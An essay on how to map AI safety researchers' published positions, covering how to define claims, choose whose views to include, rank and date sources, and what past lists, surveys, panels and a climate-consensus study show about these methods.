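# Mapping what AI safety researchers agree and disagree on from their published positions

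## What a map of expert positions is and what it is for

AI safety studies how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or systems that people can no longer control. Newcomers to the field usually want to know early on what its experts agree on. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, starts from the question of which views everyone shares, which ones people dispute and which are fringe. A position map is one way to answer that question. It is a table with named researchers on one axis and claims on the other, and each cell records what a researcher has said about a claim, and where and when they said it.

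Collecting quotations may not be enough to map expert positions, because informed readers can interpret the same words very differently. An example from autumn 2025 concerns the philosopher Will MacAskill's short, critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligent AI on current trends would kill everyone. In the review, MacAskill called the risk of misaligned AI takeover "enormously important". Two readers discussed the review in an exchange that one of them, Rob Bensinger, later posted. Bensinger works at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the other reader, Buck Shlegeris, heads the research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris thought MacAskill found the situation pretty scary, with maybe a 5% chance of takeover and AI companies that were reckless about it. Bensinger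 had barely noticed the line, and thought it might be a polite way of describing a chance of 1 in 10,000.

Those readings differ by a factor of 500, though both men are specialists who had access to the whole review. A comment under Bensinger's post, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apparently by MacAskill, rejects several of the views Bensinger had attributed to him. Someone who saw the sentence in a list of quotations would have had even less context for interpreting it.

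### Claims, positions and reasons

It would have helped to have a sentence that MacAskill could simply accept or reject, such as "the chance that AI takes over from humanity this century is above 1%". From here on, a claim is a sentence precise enough to accept or reject in this way. A position is a named person's attitude to a claim at a given date: accepts, rejects, undecided or not stated. A reason is a premise or argument that the person relies on in accepting or rejecting the claim.

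For example, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, explained his view in Mounk's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*. For the claim "AI will transform the world within a year or two", the cell under Narayanan's name would hold "rejects", the year and the interview. He expects the change to take decades because many bottlenecks stand between a more capable system and any large effect on the economy. For the claim "researchers should study whether AI threatens humanity's existence", the cell would hold "accepts", because he calls such threats valid things to worry about and is glad that people work on them. A reader who knows only that he thinks AI is "normal" would probably expect him to reject the second claim too.

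Claims in this area rely on a handful of terms, most of which mean different things to different speakers. One is "AI safety" itself, which Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared to "election integrity", something everyone in politics supports but people define to suit themselves.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) defines *alignment* as the problem of training AI systems to behave in line with human values and expectations. A misaligned system pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, loosely, AI that can do nearly everything a human mind can do. Because this loose usage had caused confusion, the paper defines a "strong" version as systems that learn, adapt, generalise, act on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans.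 *Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) says he uses "xrisk" more broadly, to include disasters that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without causing extinction. Two people who agree that AI poses an existential risk can therefore have quite different outcomes in mind. *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will, is one of several routes to such a catastrophe.

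*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI leads to catastrophe, and the number is ambiguous unless the person specifies an outcome and a period. Elon Musk has long given odds of roughly 10 to 20 percent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, but these are odds of AI "going bad", which could mean many different outcomes. Some researchers distrust such estimates altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities of existential risk from AI too unreliable to inform policy in the title of a 2024 essay, which is listed in *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter.

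### Maps by camp

Newspapers tend to map people by camp instead of by claim. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI development, and the press published guides to the factions. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, written by the news agency AFP, groups Amodei with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and with Yudkowsky, as "doomers". All four have warned about AI, but Amodei's company builds some of the most advanced AI, and Yudkowsky wants governments to make that illegal. The label doesn't show where they stand on whether companies may keep building more powerful systems, which is the question a legislator would most likely ask.

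The New York Times drew finer distinctions that month, sorting executives under four headings: "slow down", "shifted", "in the middle" and "speed up". But the short entries under those headings show that five executives in three of the groups accept something close to the same claim about pace. Amodei is under "slow down". Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI are under "shifted", and both had just said they agreed with Amodei about slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are "in the middle", though Hassabis had publicly supported Amodei's essay, while adding that the details still needed work, and Nadella had backed "deliberate pacing". The middle group also includes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has warned that rules slowing American model releases would hand the lead to China. The headings therefore group Hassabis with Zuckerberg rather than Amodei, which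 seems backwards on the question of pace.

A map organized by claim would force its maker to decide whether "slow down" and "deliberate pacing" are the same claim. Camp guides are useful for showing who is allied with whom and who pays for whose campaigns, but they handle changes of mind badly. Altman's move on one issue got its own category, while a position map would need only one new cell with a new date.

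### What surveys, panels and official reports can tell

For some purposes, other methods answer the outsider's question better than a map does. An anonymous survey puts the same questions to hundreds of experts, so it can estimate what share of a population holds a view, though the estimate depends on who replies. A map of a dozen famous people cannot provide such an estimate. But when a survey answer is odd, readers cannot ask the respondents to explain it, because they are anonymous. Scott Alexander described one such case on the blog Slate Star Codex. AI researchers rated their own job as the hardest to automate on a list of occupations, at about 80 years away, yet put the automation of all human jobs 125 years away. They may have had an unlisted job in mind, been influenced by the framing of the questions, or misunderstood them.

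Forecasting panels are smaller. Their members give probabilities for outcomes with fixed definitions and dates, often after long argument with each other, so a panel can test whether argument changes people's minds. *Why They Disagree* (2025) cites an adversarial collaboration in which small groups of opposing experts spent months in structured discussion of AI risk and still converged little. They disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about morals. But a panel includes only people who agreed to join, and its main result is usually a group median, so it may not show the views of the researchers a newcomer has heard of.

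Official consensus reports, by contrast, combine many experts' views into one text. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, does this for governments. Such a text gives a fair idea of what experts can safely tell a minister, but it cannot show which contributors would have gone further, or in which direction, because drafting for a large group tends to remove those differences.

Every entry in a position map can be traced to a person and a text, which is the map's particular strength. Anyone who doubts an entry can check the source, and the person can object, as MacAskill seems to have done. But the map covers only people whom somebody chose, and only what they have put on record. *Big Picture AI Safety* warns that many ideas in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI labs. Public statements can also lag behind private ones. In *AI Researchers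 On AI Risk*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex post, Alexander quoted the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell as reporting that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue very serious. A map made that year from published statements would have missed their concern.

### Attempts since 2015

Alexander's post was an early attempt at such a map, a list of quotations from eminent researchers who took AI risk seriously. Lists like this show that respected people hold a view, but they are little help in comparing their positions, because each person quoted is answering a different question.

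Interviews address that problem by letting someone ask. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) reported that all five seemed to expect AI to reach human level without a sudden jump, and that several thought people would fix problems as they arose. The interviews also revealed gaps in researchers' understanding of each other's views, which a list of quotations would not have shown. Gleave and Shah were full-time researchers in a small field, yet Gleave said it bothered him not to know why colleagues had reached different conclusions, and Shah said he had no clear picture of MIRI's reasons for expecting a fast transition.

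Interviews have to be summarised, which can introduce errors. A reader commenting on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* pointed out that one sentence of the summary made two claims at once. The sentence gave Shah's "unusually large" 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

By 2022 there was enough written argument to review as literature. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022), by a team at DeepMind, summarised the best-known threat models, which are accounts of the causal steps by which AI could bring about a catastrophe. The companion post, *Clarifying AI X-risk*, sorted them by technical cause and by path to disaster. The technical causes were specification gaming, in which the training process rewards the wrong behaviour, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that goes wrong in new situations while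 its abilities carry over intact. The path ran through either a single misaligned system that seeks power or many interacting systems that people cannot easily switch off. Five of the threat models, by Joseph Carlsmith, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra, Richard Ngo and Shah, combined both technical causes and led to a misaligned system that seeks power.

The team concluded that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest, though they still differ over how hard alignment is and what would count as solving it. This is evidence of shared reasoning, but it is limited, partly because Shah wrote one of the five models and also helped review them. Also, when the team agreed on its own threat model, it asked how a catastrophe would most likely happen if one did, so people with a P(doom) of 1% and of 90% could give the same answer.

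*AI Views Snapshots* (Bensinger, December 2023) complained that online debate had shrunk to asking which tribe someone belonged to, and offered a blank chart of questions that people could fill in and share to map their own views. With self-reports, the mapmaker doesn't have to guess what someone meant, but the map includes only people who are willing to fill in the chart.

Two efforts followed in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues, who have sharply opposed expectations of AI, wrote down together what they all accept, under eleven headings. To work at a larger scale, *Why They Disagree* used an algorithm to extract the arguments of optimists and pessimists from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. It pools the main arguments on each side, so it maps reasons more than the people who hold them.

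The most systematic attempt so far is *Solving the Right Problem*, a review of existing threat models by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute that is under way in 2026. The team set the inclusion criteria in a pre-registered protocol. It drew the initial documents from academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, and is asking experts to send in whatever the search missed. The review is the first stage of a longer project to work toward researcher consensus. Because the review is organized by document, someone would still have to link the threat models to the people who hold them today.

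### Who uses such maps, and what a wrong one costs

General readers are the largest group, and by September 2026 they were scrambling to keep up with terms like "recursive self-improvement" and "p(doom)", according to The Straits Times' *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate*. A newcomer who plans to join the field has more to lose from an inaccurate map, because it influences what they choose to work on. If the map shows consensus when only a vocal group agrees, they may spend years on a problem that many of their future colleagues think is the wrong one.

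Journalists mostly go wrong by copying each other's sources. Alexander complained in 2015 that article after article quoted only the same couple of sceptics, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Opposite headlines can then both appear to have expert backing. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni wrote "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", and *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* replied in MIT Technology Review. The reply pointed out that Etzioni had criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, and had then surveyed AI researchers himself to refute Bostrom.

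The serious mistake for policymakers is to treat separate claims as one. Nielsen argues that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that AI poses no existential risk. He worries mainly that superintelligence would make it far easier for people to create catastrophic technologies, such as engineered viruses. A map with a single column for "AI is an existential risk" would not show that difference, and an official who used it might drop biosecurity measures because a rogue superintelligence seemed implausible. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written at the think tank RAND with policymakers in mind, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies, which is hard to do while the parties misdescribe one another.

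Funders have often worked from something less formal than a map. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review of the area for grantmaking, mentions several years of informal discussions as background. At the time, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year, so one large donor's picture of who believed what could have redirected much of the field. Funders also look for gaps, and a gap on a map can mislead them. DeepMind's grid of threat models had empty boxes for catastrophes that arise from many interacting systems, but the team noted that it had not analysed that case much. A donor looking only at the grid could reasonably take the empty boxes for a neglected topic and pay to fill them.

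## Choosing whose positions to include

The choice of whose positions to include in a map can determine its result. In an invented example, three mapmakers want to know whether experts accept the claim "there is at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100". Each picks 20 researchers by a different rule and looks up what they have said.

| Rule | Who gets in | Accept | Share |
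|---|---|---|---|
| Works on AI safety | 20 safety researchers | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Four from each school of thought | 4 safety researchers (4 accept), 4 campaigners for a pause (4), 4 AI company researchers (2), 4 academic machine learning researchers (1), 4 AI ethics researchers (1) | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Most cited | 13 academic machine learning researchers (2 accept), 5 AI company researchers (3), 2 safety researchers (2) | 7 of 20 | 35% |

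In the example, one mapmaker can report near-unanimity while another reports that most experts reject the claim, even though no researcher changes their mind and no mapmaker misreads a statement. This can happen even if a few researchers appear in all three samples. Averaging the three results gives 62%, which isn't the share of any group a reader could name.

The 60% is the hardest of the three figures to interpret because it depends on how the mapmaker divides the field. If the mapmaker treats academic machine learning and AI ethics as one school and takes four people from it, one of whom accepts the claim, the sample shrinks to 16 people. Eleven of them accept the claim, so the share rises to 69%.

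### Rules for picking names

Citation counts, professorships and prizes are public, so choosing researchers by these criteria leaves the mapmaker little room to favour friends. Oren Etzioni used a rule of this kind for a survey of expert opinion that he reported in MIT Technology Review (2016). He asked 193 fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, about two thirds of them chose "in more than 25 years", a quarter chose "never" and nobody chose the next ten years.

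The fellows were a well-defined group, but they had earned the honour by advancing AI, and some may never have studied how advanced systems could go wrong. Their answers also didn't show who was worried about AI. Stuart Russell, who had publicly warned about AI for years, answered "more than 25 years".

People who work on AI safety have studied the question, but many of them took the job because they were already worried. A reader of Scott Alexander's 2015 post on Slate Star Codex compared them to astrophysicists, who seem unusually hopeful about life on Mars, perhaps because hopeful people go into the field. Alexander replied that he could accept critics distrusting AI researchers as biased, as long as the same critics didn't also dismiss outsiders as ignorant, since that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups could be untrustworthy for different reasons. That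 seems right, and someone mapping these positions can account for it by including both researchers and outsiders and reporting their totals separately.

Researchers can also be selected by what they say they work on. The survey reported in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* had checkboxes for people who had done a lot of technical safety research or a lot of research on governance and strategy. But the sender still had to choose who received the survey, and one of the groups contacted directly was the research team at MIRI, where concern about AI is almost a requirement for the job.

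Signed statements provide a list of people who have taken a public position, though a signer may not agree with every sentence of the text. Selecting people by signature also leaves out those whose employers forbid them to sign, and any view that nobody has written a letter for.

Peer nomination, in which experts name the colleagues they think most worth hearing, can find influential people who publish little. But experts nominate people they know and respect, so the result depends heavily on whom the mapmaker asks first.

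Sampling from each known school guarantees that the map shows a range of views. But the map's percentages then mean little, for the reason the 69% illustrates, so printing a separate count for each school is safer. The mapmaker also has to decide who represents each school, because a founder and a typical member may hold quite different views.

### Two lists from 2015

In the spring of 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had recently voiced concern about AI. The writer Ramez Naam pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher, and in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) he quoted four AI researchers: Etzioni, Michael Littman, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. Naam added his own thoughts but noted that he had only managed AI researchers.

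The four quotations don't all reject the same claim. Etzioni argues that intelligence doesn't bring a will of its own. Littman calls it unrealistic that computers will suddenly wake up and turn on people, but he takes nearer dangers such as trading crashes and power cuts seriously. Ng says that most people he talks to don't think the field is on a path to consciousness. Someone could accept that and still fear an unconscious system. LeCun, in the passage Naam chose, only remarks that most people who ask about a superintelligence removing its own safeguards are not AI researchers.

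Alexander wrote "AI Researchers on AI Risk" that May as a counter-list. He included only people who worked in AI or machine learning and were either full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers or very well respected scientists at big companies. They also had to have made several strong statements about extreme risk from superintelligent AI, a near-term "singularity" (roughly, the point at which machines design ever better machines and surpass human intelligence), or both. The post profiles ten living researchers, plus Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good.

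The list cannot measure how common concern is among AI researchers, because it includes only people who have stated concern. It would look the same whether half of all AI researchers were worried or only one in a hundred.

Alexander's list is enough to refute Popular Science's claim that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, now or in the future. Refuting it takes only one worried researcher of undoubted standing, and Alexander had several, among them Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. But at most eleven of the twelve experts listed were worried. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, was included because he predicted that machines would surpass humans by 2050, but he welcomed the prospect and thought of robots as humanity's heirs.

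Alexander seems to have known this limit. He turned to a survey for what researchers in general expected, and warned that people who took human-level AI seriously might have been more likely to answer it.

Alexander went further and argued that believers and sceptics hardly disagreed, since both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work and neither wanted panic or a ban. To support this, he quoted two supposed sceptics more fully. LeCun had said that people still needed to think about an AI uprising and set guidelines, even if it was very unlikely and far off. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had said that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort. Both quotations are good evidence of what the two men thought. Within days, Krakovna (2015) summarised the post for the Future of Life Institute in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* and concluded that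 "AI researchers agree" that hype is bad and research into the risks is good. That may well have been true, but Alexander had chosen the believers for their strong statements and the sceptics because journalists kept quoting them, so neither group could represent AI researchers in general.

### A poll of summit attendees

Surveys have the same problem when the respondents come from one guest list. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures, including nine who gave 70% or more.

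The lowest answer in the summit sample was 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that in a much larger AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, half of the respondents gave 5% or more to a similar outcome. Allowing for differences in wording, the least worried person in the summit sample was about as worried as the median respondent in the larger survey.

The organisers warned that their respondents were self-selected and had probably already concluded that these risks deserved attention. Some readers still objected to the description of attendees as "leaders and key thinkers" in the field. One critic argued that the invitations favoured one cluster of like-minded people, centred on effective altruism and two of its office hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic guessed that this cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about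 existential risk and AI safety.

The same critic disliked that the organisers polled people after giving them a reading list that included memos by prominent members of the cluster. The memos urged more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 readers polled wanted more resources for that problem.

One organiser agreed that an event about existential risk attracts people with a certain outlook, but thought the reading list had mattered less than the critic supposed. Attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were prominent, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

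Another commenter thought this reply missed the point, because several groups outside the cluster also care about existential risk. The commenter named the people around MIRI, the Pause AI campaign, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and a loose group interested in interactions among many AI systems and human institutions. Someone who had attended thought that about two and a half of those five had decent representation. The commenter worried more about seniority, because each group has only a few people whose thinking the others follow, and a poll of everyone at a gathering of this size averages those few with many others.

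The commenter's proposed test was whether the organisers invited the few people in each group who are the biggest critics of the consensus view, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky for MIRI and Dan Hendrycks for academic machine learning. Without knowing the guest list, the commenter guessed that the Summit would get a medium score. Because the answers were anonymous, readers can't tell whether any such critics were among the 59 respondents.

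Checking whether the strongest critics from different groups accept a claim is a good way for a position map to test its range of support. If the strongest critics from five groups all accept it, the claim probably has wide support. But this is a bad way to measure how common a view is, because the strongest critics are unusual members of their own groups. It also doesn't settle who should represent each group. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and I suspect few machine learning professors would choose the head of a safety organisation to represent them.

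### Sorting 1,372 climate researchers

In a much larger precedent from climate science, *Expert credibility in climate change* (Anderegg et al., 2010) sorted 1,372 researchers using public documents that carried their names. It classed researchers as "convinced" if they had contributed to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) or signed one of four statements calling for action, and as "unconvinced" if they had signed statements doubting human-caused warming.

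The team then dropped everyone with fewer than 20 climate publications and ranked the remaining 908 people by how much they had published. The unconvinced made up one of the top 50 (2%), three of the top 100 (3%) and five of the top 200 (2.5%). The team concluded that 97 to 98% of the most active climate researchers accept that humans are warming the planet.

Sorting people by documents produced some mistakes. Three people were placed in both groups, and Scientific American's *Experto Crede* explained how. A film by climate contrarians had quoted the oceanographer Carl Wunsch selectively. Gordon Swaters, a mathematician, found his name on a letter to Canada's prime minister and immediately withdrew it. Only John Christy, who had helped with the IPCC report and also dissented in public, fit both labels. Another researcher complained that the team had classed him as unconvinced because of a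 statement he signed in 1992. He was the only unconvinced person in the top 50, so the whole 2% comes from that signature.

Slate attacked the ranking. Some sceptics said that journals shut them out. If so, they would have published less however good they were, so a publication count can't distinguish exclusion from lack of expertise. Citation counts are flawed for a different reason: citation habits vary between fields. The most cited paper by Freeman Dyson, a great physicist and a climate sceptic, had 749 citations, fewer than the top papers of several dozen climate scientists whom few people would rank above him.

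In a later commentary, Anderegg, Prall and colleagues answered the first objection with data on training. In a sample of the unconvinced, 30% had no documented doctorate or had one outside the natural sciences, against an estimated 5% of mainstream climate researchers. This is a fairly strong reply because journal editors don't control who gets a doctorate.

Other critics doubted that two groups were enough. Gavin and Eric (2010), in *What do climate scientists think?*, found the rankings reasonable but were not sure that every signatory of a letter believed every point in it. Eric also objected to some of the classifications in the underlying database, because he thought labelling people by anything beyond their own declared position invites guilt by association. Anderegg, Prall and Harold (2010), in *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff*, conceded that their method could not distinguish positions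 within the unconvinced group. They preferred a crude division based on what people had signed to a finer one based on their own guesses about beliefs and motives.

Only 117 of the 619 IPCC contributors had also signed one of the four statements, so the team was inferring a position from authorship for most of the others. It therefore repeated the analysis without relying on IPCC authorship and got similar results. Anyone mapping researchers' positions could run the same kind of check.

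Much of the rest doesn't apply to AI safety. The climate team sorted people by their views on a claim about the past, that human emissions caused much of the warming of the previous half century. Many disputed claims in AI safety are about systems nobody has built yet, and a long publication record is weak evidence that someone can forecast what those systems will do.

Publication counts would also misrepresent who matters in the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) points out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to it, and new work often appears first in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. Ranking people by journal papers would probably put Yudkowsky near the bottom, and ranking them by citations would favour those whose papers made AI more capable.

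The choice of experts also matters less in climate science, because nearly all of them agree. *It's settled* (dana1981, 2016) reports that estimates of the consensus on human-caused warming range from 90% to 100% depending on the measure, and that most are 97%. A careless selection rule might change the measured consensus by a few percentage points there, but in AI safety it could turn a majority into a minority.

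### Groups that maps often leave out

AI ethics researchers study harms such as biased decisions and the mistreatment of workers, many of which are already happening. One reader of the summit survey observed that these researchers rarely attend a meeting on existential security, and they may be just as hard to reach by nomination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences into safety, ethics or a mixture by keyword, and examined who wrote with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. If nominations follow similar ties, a chain that starts among safety researchers will rarely reach an ethicist.

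But the same data make it hard to assign each person to one school. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so a single label would fit about half of them poorly.

The effect of leaving ethicists out depends on the claim. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) identifies the likelihood of AI escaping human control as arguably the main difference between the safety and ethics communities. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents they can't control, whereas ethics researchers consider this very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. Both communities believe that technology companies usually fail to take ethics and responsibility seriously. Adding ethicists to a map would therefore lower agreement on the claim about control and probably leave agreement on the claim about companies roughly unchanged.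 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who compared 3,550 papers from the two fields, likewise found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Academic machine learning researchers are difficult to include for a different reason. Many have never published a view on catastrophic risk. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that research on such risks often meets with scepticism, even among experts. Sceptics who find the topic uninteresting have little reason to write about it, so a map built from published statements will tend to pick up the academics who feel strongly either way, as both lists did in 2015. An anonymous survey is better at reaching the rest.

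Researchers in China are missing from most of the efforts described so far. The only link to China in the two 2015 lists is Ng's job at the search company Baidu. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of their safety papers from a list of some 35 organisations, whose only Chinese entry is a pair of research groups at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The gap matters most for claims about international competition. Mark Zuckerberg's warning about China, for example, is partly a prediction about Chinese developers, and a map without Chinese researchers can include only what outsiders expect those developers to do. Filling the gap requires someone who can read Chinese, and a team without such a person should at least say in the map's title that it covers only English-language sources.

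## Gathering statements and dating them

With the names settled, the mapmaker needs statements to put in the cells. Well-known researchers have usually left plenty of them, in papers, podcasts, newspapers and arguments on social media, and some kinds are much better evidence of belief than others. A reasonable default ranking, from best to worst, looks like this:

| Kind of source | Why it ranks there | What it can hide |
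|---|---|---|
| Argument by a single author | The person chose every word and had room for reasons and qualifications | Pressure from an employer, or a wish to win over a particular audience |
| Co-authored paper | Every author approved the text | Who gave way to whom, and how firmly each author holds the view |
| Interview transcript | The interviewer can ask what the person meant | Cuts by an editor, and remarks the person would not repeat in writing |
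| Press quotation | The words are usually real | The question, the sentences around the quotation, and why the journalist picked it |
| Social media post | The words come straight from the person | Most qualifications, and the argument the person was answering |

Paul Christiano's statement of September 2026 belongs in the top row. Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had just joined the company's nonprofit board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term, which he put at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Readers can tell from these figures what he means by "meaningful", whereas they had to guess what MacAskill meant by "enormously important". The figures also imply that he expects the danger to grow, since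 a 4% risk in the first year leaves an average of nearly 6% in each of the other two.

Readers still have to allow for Christiano's new role as a director. One commenter thought it important context that he had written more softly than he would have without that role, but found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

Employers can also prevent a statement from being published. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had promised a sequel to an earlier forecast before OpenAI hired him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the job limited what he could speculate about in public, and the sequel only came after he left in 2024. A map made while he worked there would have included little new from him, though he clearly had views. Leaving doesn't always lift the restriction. Christiano confirmed under his statement that he had signed OpenAI's standard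 leaving agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never addressed this publicly. It is therefore worth recording a person's employer at the time of each statement, and any former employer they may have promised not to criticise.

Co-authored texts usually hide how strongly each author holds a shared claim. The joint essay that Asterisk published in November 2025 is an exception. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini drafted it from conversations with the other authors, who rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. All of them accepted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but Narayanan and Kapoor did so because they don't expect it any time soon, while the *AI 2027* authors agreed "only barely".

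Press reports of Christiano's statement show why quotations rank lower. Chivers (2026) quoted him accurately in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but the headline was about extinction. Christiano had made the weaker claim that "most people could die" after a loss of control of superintelligence. When the OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment, it quoted him as excited to join the team. In his own statement, he also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Someone mapping researchers' positions would need that sentence and could only find it reliably in the original.

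Social media comes last because a post is often part of an argument, and later readers can't see the rest. But a post can be good evidence when it gives a blunt yes or no. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that this was "a terrible idea", as reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). His post is enough to enter "rejects" in that cell.

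### Two ways of searching

Someone who searches from memory will mostly find statements that were already famous. Written search rules help with this. Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute use such rules for *Solving the Right Problem*, their review of threat models, under way in 2026. The review includes documents that propose or substantially develop either a threat model, with its causal steps, or a scheme for classifying such models. It excludes work on bias, privacy or misinformation that has no connection to an existential outcome, documents that only cite other people's threat models, and documents about remedies that take the threat for granted.

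To find missing documents, the team asks experts to think first of threat models they know, then of where they read about them, and to check the existing list before sending anything. A suggestion needs only a title and a link. The document must be public, with an identifiable author and a stable address, but it can be a book chapter, a website or a blog post. The team asks experts to suggest a document when in doubt and screens every suggestion itself.

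Because the team registered its rules in advance, it would have trouble quietly dropping an awkward paper later, and others could repeat the search. The call for documents should also catch work that the databases miss, but as with other peer nomination, experts will mostly send documents they already know.

A position map using these rules would have to drop two of the exclusions. A researcher who mentions in passing that someone else's threat model is convincing has stated a position, even if the document develops no threat model. A paper about remedies can also reveal which threat its author takes seriously. The map would also need a search by person, because people reviewing documents for threat models have no reason to look for another statement by a researcher whose model they already have.

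Podcasts contain much material that no academic database covers. One developer built a semantic search over 392 episodes from shows including *80,000 Hours*, *AXRP* and Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Semantic search matches passages by meaning instead of exact wording, so a query about P(doom) can find a guest who gives odds of catastrophe without using the term. Each result has a timestamp, so it is quick to check.

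A person's own statement can be much more informative than other people's guesses about their views. According to the developer, MacAskill put the chance of "doom" at 10 to 20% on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, while calling himself optimistic. If "doom" there meant roughly what "takeover" meant in Shlegeris and Bensinger's exchange about his review, their guesses at his estimate were both too low.

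A search tool returns the passage that best matches the query, so it can miss a qualification the speaker makes two minutes later. The developer's summary reports that Christiano describes conflict between people and AI as "little green men getting ugly". Nobody could match that phrase to a claim without hearing the surrounding conversation.

The choice of shows also skews the results. When the developer posted P(doom) estimates ranging from 10% to 99%, a reader objected that people who go on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term at all, tend to have higher estimates. The developer agreed, and added that sceptics like LeCun and Ng rarely appear on those shows and usually attack the premise when they do. A search for numbers would therefore miss them even in those episodes. It is sensible to use such a tool to find the passage, then listen to several minutes on either side and record the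 episode and time.

### Checking a page of quotations

AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects statements by nine people, from Geoffrey Hinton to Sam Altman. In a notice at the top, the compilers describe it as an incomplete early draft that may contain errors. They also warn that quotations can lack context or be out of date, and that they expect "strong selection bias" in both whom they quote and which statements they include.

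The age of some quotations is a visible problem. Both of Dario Amodei's date from 2017, before Anthropic existed, and in one of them he says that not building AI "isn't an option". In September 2026 he called for a global slowdown. The two positions are compatible, but a reader could not infer the call for a slowdown from the 2017 quotation.

The worst errors, though, are in entries that aren't quotations. The page lists five of the nine people as signatories of the March 2023 pause letter: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus, Altman and Amodei. Lists of the letter's notable signatories include the first three. Carrier Management (2023), which republished a Bloomberg report, also names Russell as a supporter and reports that Bengio's institute confirmed he signed.

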